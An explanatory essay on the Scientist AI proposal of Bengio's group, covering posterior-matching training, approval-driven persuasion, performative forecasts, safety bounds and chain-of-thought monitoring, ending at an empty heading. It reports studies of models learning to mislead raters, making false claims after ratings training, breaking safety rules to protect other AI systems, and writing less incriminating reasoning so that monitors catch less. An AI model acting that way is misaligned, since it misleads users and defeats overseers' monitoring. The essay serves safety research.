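LawZero plans to train small models to match a posterior instead of a reviewer's score. Bengio and colleagues expect such a system to gain nothing from being believed. Here, a network gains from persuading people if training strengthens whatever makes its text more convincing, whether or not the text is true. Training that matches the posterior exactly doesn't do this. But persuasive falsehoods can still return because real training only approximates the posterior, and because people may choose among the system's outputs afterwards.

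### What the posterior takes into account

The posterior probability of a theory T, given the data D, is

P(T | D) = P(T) × P(D | T) / Z.

P(T) is the theory's prior probability, which halves with each extra bit of length. P(D | T) is the likelihood, or how probable the theory makes the data. Z is the sum of P(T) × P(D | T) over all theories, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

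Suppose the hospital has lost most of its records and has them for only six of the 22 patients who can separate the drug theory from the drift theory. Each of the six readings is twice as likely under the drift theory as under the drug theory, so together they are 2⁶ = 64 times as likely. But the drift theory takes 4 more bits to write, because it must specify a ward and a rate of drift, so its prior odds are 1 to 16.

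| Theory | Relative prior | Relative fit | Weight (prior × fit) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 16 | 1 | 16 | 20% |
| Drift | 1 | 64 | 64 | 80% |

The calculation does not depend on the reviewers' reaction, so the answer would be the same even if nobody ever read the report.

With two theories, Z is 16 + 64 = 80, but nobody can compute the sum over every possible theory. So even if a single theory's weight is easy to work out, its share of the total isn't, because that requires dividing by Z.

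### Learning to write theories in proportion

Generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which Bengio helped develop, are one way around this problem. A GFlowNet builds an object, such as a molecule or a sentence, step by step. It is trained to produce each object with probability proportional to a score called its reward. If each theory's reward is its prior times its likelihood, the trained network should write each theory with its posterior probability.

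Most of this training uses a loss called trajectory balance. For a text written from left to right, the loss on a theory x is

(ln(Z × π(x)) − ln R(x))²,

where π(x) is the probability that the network writes x and R(x) is the theory's weight. Z is now a number the network has to learn along the way. Suppose it has learned the correct value, 80, but writes each theory half the time. For the drug theory, Z × π is 40 and the weight is 16, so the loss is (ln 2.5)² = 0.84. For the drift theory, the weight is 64 and the loss is 0.22. Training lowers both by making the network write the drug theory less often, until it does so 20% of the time. Then 80 × 0.2 = 16 and 80 × 0.8 = 64, and both losses are zero.

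The loss is zero for every theory only when the network matches the posterior. Zero loss means that Z × π(x) = R(x) for each theory x. If we add this up over all theories, the left side is Z, because the probabilities π(x) add up to 1, and the right side is the sum of the weights. So Z must equal that sum, and each π(x) must be the theory's weight divided by it, which is the theory's posterior probability. A network that wrote the drug theory slightly more often than that to please someone would have a positive loss.

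The proof needs one addition when a network can build the same object in several orders. For example, a network that draws a causal theory arrow by arrow might draw "ward affects meter" before or after "meter affects reading". The loss then compares each order with a share of the theory's weight. According to *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023), the loss has a single solution under any fixed rule for dividing the weight, and that solution samples from the target.

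*Trajectory balance* (2022) introduced the loss. Earlier losses compared neighbouring steps, so when a network found a good object, credit passed back one step at a time to the early choices that led to it. Trajectory balance credits those choices immediately, but its updates can be noisier because the network has to sample long sequences. This is a drawback for theories that take hundreds of words to write.

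### What training on approval produces

Suppose reviewers accept a report of the drug theory 90% of the time and a report of the drift theory 30% of the time. If a system writes the drug theory with probability q, its average approval is

0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.6q,

which is highest when q is 1. The system that maximises approval always writes the drug theory. The six patients make no difference to it, and six hundred wouldn't either unless the reviewers looked at them.

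Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found a milder version of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models on human approval, without intending to make them misleading, and gave people three to ten minutes to judge the models' answers to reading questions and programming problems. The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programs.

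Liang and colleagues found the same tendency in newer models in 2025, when their shopping assistants made false claims far more often after training on ratings. Research on political persuasion suggests that accuracy can also suffer when developers aim for persuasion directly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 19 models discussed political issues with almost 77,000 people. Training for persuasion increased the models' effect on opinions by up to 51%, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This can matter in the hospital even if the system isn't a brilliant persuader, because the reviewers there already favour the drug.

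Bengio and colleagues argue that extra computing power brings a posterior-matching network closer to the right probabilities, whereas a reward-maximising network may discover a way of cheating only with a lot of it. This is a reason to worry more about approval training as systems improve, though the reviewers might improve too.

### Matching the wrong thing

Replacing maximising with matching does not by itself remove the reason to persuade, because a GFlowNet matches whatever reward people give it. If the reward were approval, the network would write the drug theory, with a reward of 0.9, three times as often as the drift theory, with a reward of 0.3.

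| Target | Share of reports giving the drug theory | Share of reports reviewers accept |
|---|---|---|
| Highest approval | 100% | 90% |
| In proportion to approval | 75% | 75% |
| In proportion to posterior × approval | 43% | 56% |
| In proportion to the posterior | 20% | 42% |

A maximiser can also learn the posterior. Cundy and Gleave maximised a score minus β times the distance from a reference model. With the usual measure of distance, the best possible network under that rule writes each text with probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(score/β). If the reference is the prior, the score is the log likelihood, and β is 1, this product is the prior times the likelihood. The maximiser then writes the drug theory 20% of the time, as the GFlowNet does.

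So the protection against persuasion comes from leaving approval out of the score. The right-hand column of the table shows why a company might be tempted to put it back. Reviewers would reject 58% of the reports from an exact posterior sampler. Multiplying the posterior by approval raises the share of reports that give the drug theory from 20% to 43%, though adding a small bonus for reports that customers like might seem harmless.

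### Choosing among honest samples

Approval can also influence the reports again after a training run that worked perfectly. Suppose the hospital has an exact posterior sampler, and the reviewers ask for another report whenever they reject one. Each attempt has a 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 chance of producing an accepted drug report and a 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 chance of producing an accepted drift report. The report they finally accept therefore gives the drug theory with probability 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 43%. Requesting new reports until one is accepted has the same effect as multiplying the posterior by approval in training.

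The problem gets worse if they ask for several reports at once and keep the most convincing, even though the system hasn't changed and each report is equally honest. Suppose the drug theory is the most convincing whenever it appears. They then keep it unless every sample gives the drift theory. With n samples, the probability that they keep it is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 36% for two samples, 67% for five and 89% for ten.

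The same five reports could have helped the reviewers if the reviewers had counted them. At least three of the five would give the drug theory only about 6% of the time. Hackenburg and colleagues deliberately used the first kind of selection. In one of their methods for making a model more persuasive, they generated several replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would persuade best.

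Bengio and colleagues' Predictor reports probabilities, so a doctor who asked about the drug would see 20% without counting anything. But the user can also see the statements behind an answer, and a reviewer who kept asking for explanations until one sounded right would be selecting in the same way as before.

Selection can also happen between whole systems. Bengio and colleagues forbid developers from choosing between saved versions of the Predictor based on the effects of its answers, and allow only comparisons based on the fixed training data. But that rule covers only developers, so if ten companies sold Predictors with slightly different priors, hospitals could still buy the one whose answers their reviewers liked best.

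A posterior over theories also doesn't determine how a report is worded. Somebody has to turn "the meter reads a point lower each week" into a report. If a language model trained on ratings does it, raters' approval affects the order and emphasis, which are mostly what Giannouris and colleagues' models changed.

### Theories the training never tries

The uniqueness proof needs the loss to be zero for every theory, but training measures it only on the theories it tries. Suppose the network writes the drug theory almost every time and has learned that Z is 16. The loss on the drug theory is (ln(16 × 1 / 16))² = 0, so training appears complete even though the network is missing 80% of the posterior.

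*Boosted GFlowNets* (2025) gives the formal condition that sampling has to cover every valid way of building an object. A single example can be enough to reveal the mismatch. If this network wrote the drift theory once in a thousand times and was given that theory to score, the loss would be (ln(16 × 0.001 / 64))², or about 69, and training would quickly raise the theory's probability. The difficulty is finding the example. GFlowNets can learn from theories they didn't write, or from a version of the network that explores more. *GFlowPO* (2026) combines the second method with a store of earlier samples, but that store can't contain a theory that nothing has yet produced.

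If the search started from every published theory, as Bengio's group proposes, the theories it missed would tend to be ones that would surprise the reviewers, such as the drifting meter. If it missed that one, the Predictor would report near-certainty that the drug works, the same answer an approval-maximising system would have given.

Bengio and colleagues distinguish this from a smaller error, in which the network has found the right theories but gives them slightly wrong probabilities. They call the resulting doubt computational uncertainty, because more computing reduces it without new data, and they would allow a safety margin for it. The margin would be misleading for the network that never tried the drift theory, because its answers may look consistent and its measured loss is zero.

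### Questions with no right answer

Even a perfectly trained Predictor has no fixed answer to some questions. The probability of y given x is

P(y | x) = P(x and y) / P(x),

and if x is impossible, this is 0 / 0. Training can check only that the answer times P(x) equals P(x and y), and every answer passes when both probabilities are zero. A reviewer might ask whether the drug works, given that the east-ward meter was accurate throughout and also lost a point a week. The Predictor could answer 5% or 95% at no cost.

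A more realistic case is a question that assumes something false for safety. To keep a prediction from fulfilling itself, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the Predictor what would happen if nobody saw its answer. If the training data made it certain that the hospital reads every answer, that assumption would contradict the data, and the Predictor would be free to answer anything. Bengio and colleagues consider this dangerous because a hidden process could use that freedom to influence events without raising the loss. Training gives the network no reason to use the freedom to persuade, but it also does nothing to remove a persuasive habit the network picked up elsewhere, for instance if it started out as a language model.

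Their remedy is a guardrail that rejects questions whose premise is impossible or nearly so. Near-impossible premises are a problem because they turn small errors into large ones. If a premise has a probability of one in a million, an error of one in ten million in the probability of premise and conclusion together changes the answer by 10 percentage points. But the guardrail has to estimate the premise's probability to decide whether to reject a question, so it also depends on the network being accurate about very rare events.

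### Who chooses the prior

The drift theory was 4 bits longer than the drug theory in one language. In a language with no short way to describe a drifting instrument, it might be 8 bits longer. Its prior odds would then be 1 to 256, and since it fits the data 64 times better, its posterior odds would be 1 to 4. With the same six patients, the drug theory would have a probability of 80% and the drift theory 20%, the reverse of the earlier result.

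With enough data, the prior hardly matters. If the hospital had kept the records of all 22 patients, the drift theory would still be ahead by more than 16,000 to 1 despite the 8-bit handicap. The prior matters most when evidence is scarce, which is also when people are likely to rely on a system's judgement.

Ordinary languages have short names for familiar things, so a prior based on such a language favours explanations people already use. That is often sensible, since familiar causes are common. But it also pulls the answers towards what reviewers expect, even when nobody rewards approval.

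Bengio and colleagues require the prior to be broad and neutral, and their safety result excludes the possibility that someone designs the prior or the data to steer the answers. That leaves out a fairly obvious way to persuade. A drug company that supplied the language for theories could give "the drug works" a very short name, which would shift every hospital's posterior toward that claim even if training matched the posterior correctly. Outsiders could inspect a written language, but they would have much more trouble inspecting a prior that was itself a neural network.

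### A theory with a strategist inside

Some theories are about people acting strategically. For example, a good Predictor should consider the theory that "a salesman tampered with the meter". A theory whose predictions are themselves strategic is a harder case. It would predict everything in the records correctly, then answer a question that matters in whatever way served some hidden goal. If such theories have much posterior probability, a system that matches the posterior will also reproduce their persuasion.

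Bengio and colleagues first reply that adding a goal to a theory takes extra bits, and 10 extra bits make it 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less probable. If the strategic theory matches the honest drift theory on all the recorded cases, the data can never separate them, and the strategic theory keeps about 0.1% of the probability. Because the Predictor averages over theories, the strategic theory could then move an answer by only about a tenth of a percentage point. That is negligible for the blood-pressure trial but not for a guardrail that has to detect risks of one in a thousand. There are also 1,024 ways to add 10 bits. If all of them produced strategic theories, their combined probability would equal that of the honest theory, so the reply depends on few of them doing so. Bengio and colleagues think that elaborate strategic behaviour would take many more than 10 bits.

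Christiano's 2016 post *What does the universal prior actually look like?* considers a prior that covers all computer programs and favours short ones. Some short programs describe the laws of a simple universe and let it run. The laws take few bits even if intelligent beings eventually develop there. Those beings might work out that somebody elsewhere is making decisions with this kind of prior, using predictions taken from some part of their universe. They would then have a motive to make that part match the other world's data until a decision came up that they wanted to influence. The match would give their program a high posterior. The program needs no extra bits to specify their goals, because the goals follow from the laws.

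The 1,024 figure doesn't settle this, because the program competes with the true theory instead of extending it. Bengio and colleagues' second reply is better. Their network has limited computing power, so any computation used for long-term plans makes its predictions worse somewhere else. Simulating a universe until it produced strategists would take far more computing power than any real Predictor would have, and the network can't find that a theory fits the data if it can't compute what the theory predicts. But the promise of accuracy depends on adding computing power, which weakens this protection. Any machine people could build would probably still have too little for the simulation, but the accuracy proofs assume an unlimited supply.

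The 2026 paper's third reply is that a posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself. If a theory with a hidden agent came to dominate, Bengio and colleagues expect questions about the Predictor's explanations to reveal it. An honest posterior that gave such an agent substantial probability would also predict more harm, so the guardrail would withhold more answers. This reply works when the agent appears among the statements that make up the theory. In Christiano's example, the program lists only physical laws, and a reader would have to work out that the world they describe has inhabitants. Bengio and colleagues had already written in 2025 that this threat needs more research. Their separate bound on dangerous Predictors covers the possibility that the strategic agent is in the network's weights and not in any theory.

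### How far the training has been scaled

*FlowRL* (2025) applied trajectory balance, a GFlowNet training objective, to large language models that solve mathematics problems, though with a different target. It used a small extra network to estimate Z for each problem.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, found that the extra network, which estimates Z, caused problems. The language model is already trained and needs only small changes, while the network for Z must learn from scratch in a few hundred updates. When they replaced its estimates with random numbers, average accuracy was 36.19%, compared with 35.61% with the real estimates. In one FlowRL training run, the size of the update exceeded a million in 55 of 421 steps. With their own method, it never went above about 6.

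Their method estimates Z from the answers themselves. Each answer implies a value of Z, which is its weight divided by the probability that the network writes it. When the network matches the posterior, these values are all the same. In the hospital example, a network that writes each theory half the time gets 16 / 0.5 = 32 from the drug theory and 64 / 0.5 = 128 from the drift theory, because it writes the drug theory too often and the drift theory too rarely. At 20% and 80%, both give 80. Liu and colleagues average the logarithms of the implied values over a group of sampled answers, then adjust each answer's probability to bring the values closer together.

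A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way reached a rating of 2048 on the programming-contest site Codeforces, 144 points above its FlowRL counterpart. Training was also stable for a 235-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues note that their mathematics describes the solution but doesn't guarantee that training reaches it. They also average over the length of each answer, which makes the match approximate.

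These experiments reward a correct answer or a program that passes its tests, and the original language model serves as the prior, so the result is not yet a posterior over theories. In the hospital example, a model trained on medical journals would probably favour the drug theory at first, because articles about trials discuss drugs far more often than faulty meters.

*GFlowPO* comes closer, because it set out to sample from a real posterior. The goal was to find instructions that make a language model perform well, and the initial target was a prior over instructions times the likelihood of some training examples. On most tasks, that likelihood was only weakly related to accuracy on new questions, so the researchers replaced it with the number of training questions answered correctly. This is a reasonable substitute when the questions have an answer key, but for scientific theories someone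 would have to decide which past theories counted as correct. If reviewers decided, their approval would again be part of the target.

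## Can a predictor without goals mislead?

If reviewers' approval is not part of the training target and training comes close to the posterior, the hospital's system gains nothing from persuading anyone. Reviewers could still form false beliefs from its answers, and people disagree about whether to call that deception.

### What deception requires

Many philosophers hold that deception must be intentional. On this view, a system without goals can't deceive anyone, however mistaken its readers end up. Lying is narrower and usually means asserting something one doesn't believe, so a footballer's feint deceives without being a lie, as Williams and colleagues explain. These definitions are hard to apply to AI, because it's controversial whether even leading models have beliefs or intentions, or can make assertions.

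Some people would not require intention for deception. They would say a system deceives if it keeps giving misleading answers that users predictably misread, whatever goes on inside it. Suppose the hospital's system reports a 20% chance that the drug works, and doctors keep taking this to mean that one patient in five benefits. On this weaker view the system deceives them, even though its number is right. Williams and colleagues object that looking for deception inside a network makes sense only if the definition of deception depends on the network's internal states.

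The 2023 survey *AI Deception* takes a middle position, requiring that the false beliefs serve some outcome. A system without goals of its own could meet this condition through its training. For example, if ratings reinforced a shopping assistant's false claims during training, the assistant keeps making them because they were rated highly.

| What counts as deception | Could a system without goals do it? |
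|---|---|
| Causing a false belief on purpose | No |
| Regularly causing false beliefs to achieve an outcome other than telling the truth | Only if the false statements persist because of their effects, for example because training rewarded them |
| Regularly giving answers that people predictably misread | Yes |

How we define deception makes no difference to patients who take a useless drug, so the hospital would also want to know how a predictor without goals could mislead without deceiving.

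### Accurate imitation of people who are wrong

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 90% chance happen 90% of the time. Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that calibration doesn't guarantee honesty, because a system can be calibrated about what people say rather than what is true.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 published reports on trials like the hospital's conclude that the drug works, but it works in only 300 of the trials. A language model that has learned the exact probabilities of the next words in these reports will conclude 90% of the time that the drug works. A doctor who takes 90% as the chance that the drug works will overestimate that chance by 60 percentage points, and training the model on more reports of the same kind wouldn't correct the error.

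The model in this example needs no goal of its own to mislead, because the goals belonged to the people who wrote the reports. But imitation can also reproduce those goals in the model. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, suggest that this could explain some behaviour that serves no user request, such as models breaking safety rules to protect other AI systems. The Scientist AI's records of who claimed what are meant to prevent this kind of imitation.

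### Errors that all lean one way

A system that estimates the truth rather than people's opinions will still make mistakes. Suppose the hospital asks about 200 drugs and each answer is wrong by 3 percentage points. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, they mostly cancel, and the hospital's estimate of how many drugs work will typically be off by less than half a drug. If every answer is 3 points too high, the hospital will overestimate the number by six.

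A predictor can make this kind of one-sided error without having a goal. For example, journals may publish successful trials more readily than failed ones, and the training data may contain no sign of the missing trials.

In his 2025 talk, Bengio proposes a way to tell a slant from a goal. He treats agency as a matter of degree and measures it by how reliably a system brings something about despite chance and opposition. By this measure the laws of physics have no agency. If the hospital noticed the slant and subtracted 3 points from every answer, the correction would work if the error had no goal behind it, because the error would stay at 3 points. A system that was trying to get drugs adopted would start adding 6 points instead. The hospital would need many answers, and the truth about each drug, to tell the two cases apart.

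### Forecasts that make themselves true

Forecasts can also change the events they describe. Bengio and colleagues call this performative prediction, a term from Perdomo and colleagues (2020). Suppose a newspaper publishes the system's forecast of whether a bank's depositors will panic this month and withdraw their money. The bank is sound, but a run would ruin it. Depositors react to the forecast as follows.

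| Published chance of a run | Chance of a run once depositors have read it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 8% |
| 40% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 80% | 92% |
| 95% | 95% |

Forecasts of 5% and 95% are both accurate. A forecast of 50% is too, but it is unstable, because revisions would amplify any small change to it. A forecaster who published 40%, saw the chance become 25% and kept revising would end up at 5%, while one who started at 60% would end up at 95%. More data about depositors wouldn't show which forecast to choose, because the table already describes exactly how they react. The choice has to depend on something else, which in a network could be an accident such as its random starting weights.

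If the newspaper publishes 95% and the run happens, the forecast was correct. Readers would still be misled about the bank, because they would assume the number reflected its finances.

Scoring the forecasts afterwards could make this much worse. Under squared-error scoring, an accurate forecast of probability p receives an average penalty of p × (1 − p), so forecasts of 5% and 95% both average 0.0475. But if depositors panicked a little more reliably, so that publishing a 98% forecast produced a 98% chance of failure, the average penalty would be only 0.0196. Training on these scores would favour the forecast that ruins the bank, because its outcome is easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that a system trained for long-term accuracy might benefit from making the world more predictable. Bengio gives the example of biased predictions that lead engineers to provide more computing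 power.

As a remedy, Bengio and colleagues propose asking what would happen if nobody read the answer. They cite earlier work by Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) on AI "oracles", systems that only answer questions. If the chance of a run would be 10% when nobody reads the forecast, then 10% is the only right answer.

A predictor can be made to forecast what would happen if nobody read its forecast. This prevents the system from choosing between futures, but the published number may no longer describe what happens once people read it. Suppose there is an 80% chance of a traffic jam on a bridge if nobody reads the forecast, and a 15% chance if drivers read "80%" and take another route. A driver who takes 80% as the chance of a jam this evening will be badly wrong.

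### Letting a written rule choose

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues handle self-fulfilling forecasts by training the Predictor to treat a published answer as an intervention, meaning something set from outside. Ordinarily, learning that a careful forecaster had published 95% would be evidence that the bank was already in trouble. When the Predictor treats the published number as an intervention, it changes its estimate of what depositors will do next but not its estimate of the bank's existing debts.

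The Predictor can then answer a question about each row of the table, such as how likely a run is if the newspaper publishes 40%. Each question has a single right answer. The scaffold searches for a number that would still be right after publication. If several numbers qualify, it chooses one by an explicit rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the one with the lowest estimated risk of harm. For the bank, it would publish 5%.

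When the scaffold does this, it steers events by selecting the future in which the bank survives, but it follows a rule that people wrote. The rule works well when one outcome is plainly harmful, but it is less useful for an election in which forecasting either candidate's victory would cause it. In 2025 the group suggested withholding forecasts that would influence elections.

Withholding a forecast can itself affect events. For example, depositors might well panic if they learned that the system had declined to give a forecast for their bank. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, but they acknowledge that cases where it is risky need separate analysis.

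Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. Suppose regulators will rescue the bank if the published chance of a run is 50% or higher, cutting the actual chance to 10%, and will otherwise do nothing, leaving it at 70%. Any published number below 50% is then too low, and any number from 50% up is too high. The scaffold may release the number with the smallest error. In whole percentages that is 49%, which the Predictor can already calculate will be 21 points too low.

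### Training that ignores consequences

A written rule is little help if training has already slanted the numbers it uses. Consequence-invariance is meant to prevent this by forbidding training to reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers, including effects that are only predicted or desired. Bengio includes predicted effects because a system that models the world could work out in training that a slanted answer would make later answers easier.

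The Predictor can still forecast consequences. In Lu and Bengio's example, it could estimate how likely a software patch is to fix a fault, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. None of these outcomes would improve its score on the training objective. Developers may later add the outcomes to the data for a new training run, where they are treated like any other records.

The 2026 paper also gives a mathematical version, in which Bengio and colleagues relabel possible futures without changing the past or any of the prior probabilities. Consequence-invariant training has to treat a Predictor and its relabelled counterpart the same way.

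In one example, a marker on a number line moves one step left or right at a time. If the published forecast of the chance that it moves right is between 25% and 75%, the actual chance equals the forecast, so any forecast in that range is accurate. Swapping left and right turns any future into its mirror image. If a Predictor is unaffected by this swap and forecasts a 70% chance of moving right at position −5, it must forecast a 30% chance at +5. At 0, it must forecast 50%.

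Such a Predictor can't steer the marker to +3 from every position. It would need a forecast above 50% at both −2 and +2, but those two forecasts must add up to 100%. It could still steer the marker towards 0, because mirroring that plan leaves it unchanged.

Bengio and colleagues require only that training favour neither side, not that every Predictor have this symmetry, since real networks make lopsided errors. If the starting networks are balanced too, training could still produce a Predictor that steers towards +3, but it would be no more likely than one that steers towards −3. The requirement is also weaker where the futures aren't mirror images. A bank run and an ordinary month don't have equal prior probabilities, so no relabelling swaps them. Bengio and colleagues say the strength of the protection depends on how many symmetries the Predictor's questions can express, but they don't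 analyse this.

The Predictor also has no memory between questions, which makes a long campaign of deception harder because it can't keep a record of its progress. A user could accidentally provide that record, for instance by pasting last month's answers into this month's question. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that a hidden agent might work out its situation from the wording of a question, and suggested leaving out references to the AI itself.

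### How rare a dangerous predictor would be

Even without a reward for steering, a Predictor might turn out to be harmful by chance. The 2026 paper's main theorem puts an upper bound on the probability of this. People specify a harm, such as the system escaping human oversight. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that harm by more than a set amount, compared with withholding every answer.

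Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into loss bands, groups whose answers are about equally far from the posterior overall. They then show that, at any point in training,

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band before training starts. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share within a band. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. This is because the overall chance is an average of the chances in each band, weighted by the probability that training is in that band, and an average can't exceed its largest term.

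The theorem is useful only if C × R is small. Bengio uses an analogy to the board game Go to argue that R is tiny. If about one move in 100 is good, a player who makes 100 random moves has a 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰, chance of making only good ones. He turns this probability into a score for agency, the number of bits needed to single out the winning strategies, which is about 664 here. Manipulating people into giving an AI system more power would similarly take a long series of well-chosen errors.

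In a more practical example from the 2026 paper, the Predictor screens a chatbot's messages to people with mental health problems. To severely harm 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 messages to each. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the share of Predictors that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

### Are the errors really independent?

The same weights produce all of a network's answers, so its errors are rarely independent. If one network in 1,000 gave low answers to every question about harm, that single fault would cause all 10,000 mistakes, and about one network in 1,000 would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues describe their figure as illustrative and don't assume independence in the theorem. They also accept that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if harmful errors barely affect the loss.

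They expect a broad fault to raise the loss and so put the network in a different band, and they require training to give substantial weight to questions about harm. This doesn't rescue the simple formula, because R is the largest share in any band, including bands with high loss that a well-trained Predictor would have left behind. An appendix deals with this by weighting each band by the chance that training is in it. Within a band, it limits the chance of danger to

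e^(a + b + c − d).

The number d measures how rare one harmful pattern of errors is, and c is the logarithm of the number of such patterns. The term b measures how far the starting networks lean towards danger, and a measures how far training leans that way by accident. If d is 50, c is 10, b is 0 and a is 20, the limit is e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion. If a is 45 instead, the limit is e⁵, which is above 1 and so rules out nothing. The authors expect a to stay small because it should depend on the number of errors the harm requires, while d should grow with the much larger number of questions the Predictor can answer.

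Go programs also give a reason for doubt. Those trained only to predict professionals' moves play far better than chance, although nobody rewards them for winning, because they pick up skill from the people they imitate. The Scientist AI answers questions about people rather than speaking as one of them, but to predict manipulators, it would still have to learn how they work. Training could therefore be more likely to produce a manipulative Predictor by accident than an estimate based on random search suggests. Bengio and colleagues say that any such bias towards dangerous predictors would come from accidental links between danger and traits that training favours, such as capability.

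R also describes networks before training with the new objective, and Bengio and colleagues' short-term plan starts that training from an existing language model. Dangerous patterns might be far more common among versions of such a model. If so, the rarity argument would give much less support to this plan, which is the one they could carry out soonest.

No one can calculate C or R directly. One proposal is to train many Predictors, search narrow loss bands for dangerous ones, and check whether anything the training procedure responds to, such as the size of its updates, predicts which ones are dangerous. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

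### Harms the bound doesn't cover

The theorem applies to harms that require many coordinated errors or very large errors. A hospital can adopt a useless drug because of one wrong answer, so the theorem does not protect the reviewers of the blood-pressure trial. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

They also don't cover misuse. Someone who wanted to start a bank run could ask an honest Predictor how depositors would react to various rumours, and accurate answers would help them do it. The guardrail might withhold those answers, but only if the designers had specified that harm and the Predictor recognised it.

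Even with a perfect posterior, answers that are safe one at a time may not be safe together. Suppose the guardrail withholds any answer that would raise the log-odds of harm by 1 or more, and releases ten answers that each raise them by 0.5. If the effects add up, the total is 5, which raises the probability of a harm from 0.1% to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues treat the safety of the whole sequence as a separate condition that someone has to check. They also leave open what happens when several Predictors interact, as when two newspapers publish forecasts about the same bank.

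The largest exclusion is agents built on the Predictor. In the design that Lu and Bengio describe, an outside scaffold receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, and the Predictor estimates what each action would do. The whole system can then pursue an outcome even if the Predictor has no preference among outcomes. A planner that proposes many actions and takes the one the Predictor rates best will also tend to select actions the Predictor has overrated, because a high rating can come from an error as well as from a good action.

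When asked in 2025 about agents with a guardrail, Bengio said they would need a design that keeps them from exploiting its weaknesses, and that he had plans for this. Lu and Bengio propose adding independent checks, monitoring, limits on the agent's access, and human review of risky actions. They describe these measures as complements to an honest Predictor but report no tests of the combination.

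## Using each channel to check the other

Lu and Bengio want independent checks around an agent, but these would help only where they catch the Predictor's mistakes. Similarly, a hospital that uses a probe to check an AI system's report benefits only if the probe sometimes succeeds where the report fails. Some researchers expect both channels to remain unreliable and would therefore combine them.

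### Two unreliable methods

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to think that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but explains why he changed his mind in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). The usual argument for interpretability is that a capable deceptive system could write whatever people want to read, but would find it much harder to fake its internal computation. Nanda thinks people who argue this way hold text to a stricter standard than interpretability. Even if no model could disguise its activations, superposition and errors in the tools would still prevent very confident conclusions. Researchers who found no sign of deception would have trouble showing that they hadn't missed it.

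He doesn't expect any method to give near-certainty about systems far more capable than people. He would rather have developers combine several imperfect methods, with interpretability adding "a valuable source of de-correlated signal". Interpretability's mistakes should tend to fall on different cases from those of methods that rely on text, such as asking many copies of a model the same question and looking for inconsistencies, or reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

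### Reasoning that a model writes before it answers

This written reasoning, called a chain of thought, can resemble activations in that training doesn't score it directly. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this happens when developers reward only the final answer. Training then changes the reasoning only as far as this helps the answers, so the reasoning may contain things that training would punish in an answer, such as a plan to mislead.

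Important reasoning should also appear in the written text because of how these networks are built. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, in which each word passes through a fixed number of layers. The result of a late layer can't return to an early layer unless the network writes a word and then reads it. Suppose a network has 80 layers and can do one step of a calculation in each. If a calculation takes 200 steps in a row, the network needs three passes, so it has to write down intermediate results at least twice. It could write them in a code nobody understands, but models first learn to write like people and tend to keep doing so.

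Leaving a dozen patients out of a report may take far fewer than 80 steps. A model might still write about the omission out of habit, and Korbak and colleagues think monitors can catch some misbehaviour that way. But when a task doesn't require written reasoning, they don't regard harmless-looking reasoning as strong evidence of safety.

The text can also become less informative. With more training on final answers alone, models may drift away from readable English. If developers reward the reasoning in training, it may look better without reflecting how the model reaches decisions. Even rewarding only the answers can change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. New kinds of network might do long calculations without writing anything. To track such changes, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes using a language model to score reasoning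 text for legibility, roughly whether a person can follow it, and coverage, how much of the necessary reasoning it includes.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning text of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (*Safety overview*, 2026). Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the phrase "substantial decrease" from the system card, the safety document published with the model. The evidence comes largely from adversarial tests, and OpenAI also found Astra better behaved than Sol overall. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond reading the reasoning.

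The two findings are hard to interpret together. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the monitor caught 80% of such cases in both models, Astra misbehaved half as often. But if the monitor relied on reasoning text and caught 80% of Sol's cases and only 40% of Astra's, the two models misbehaved equally often. OpenAI's other tests make the first explanation more likely, but the number of flags alone can't show which is correct.

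Astra also uses looped Transformers, which run activations through the same layers more than once. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed, mostly because other companies might copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning text monitorable.

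### Audits with both kinds of access

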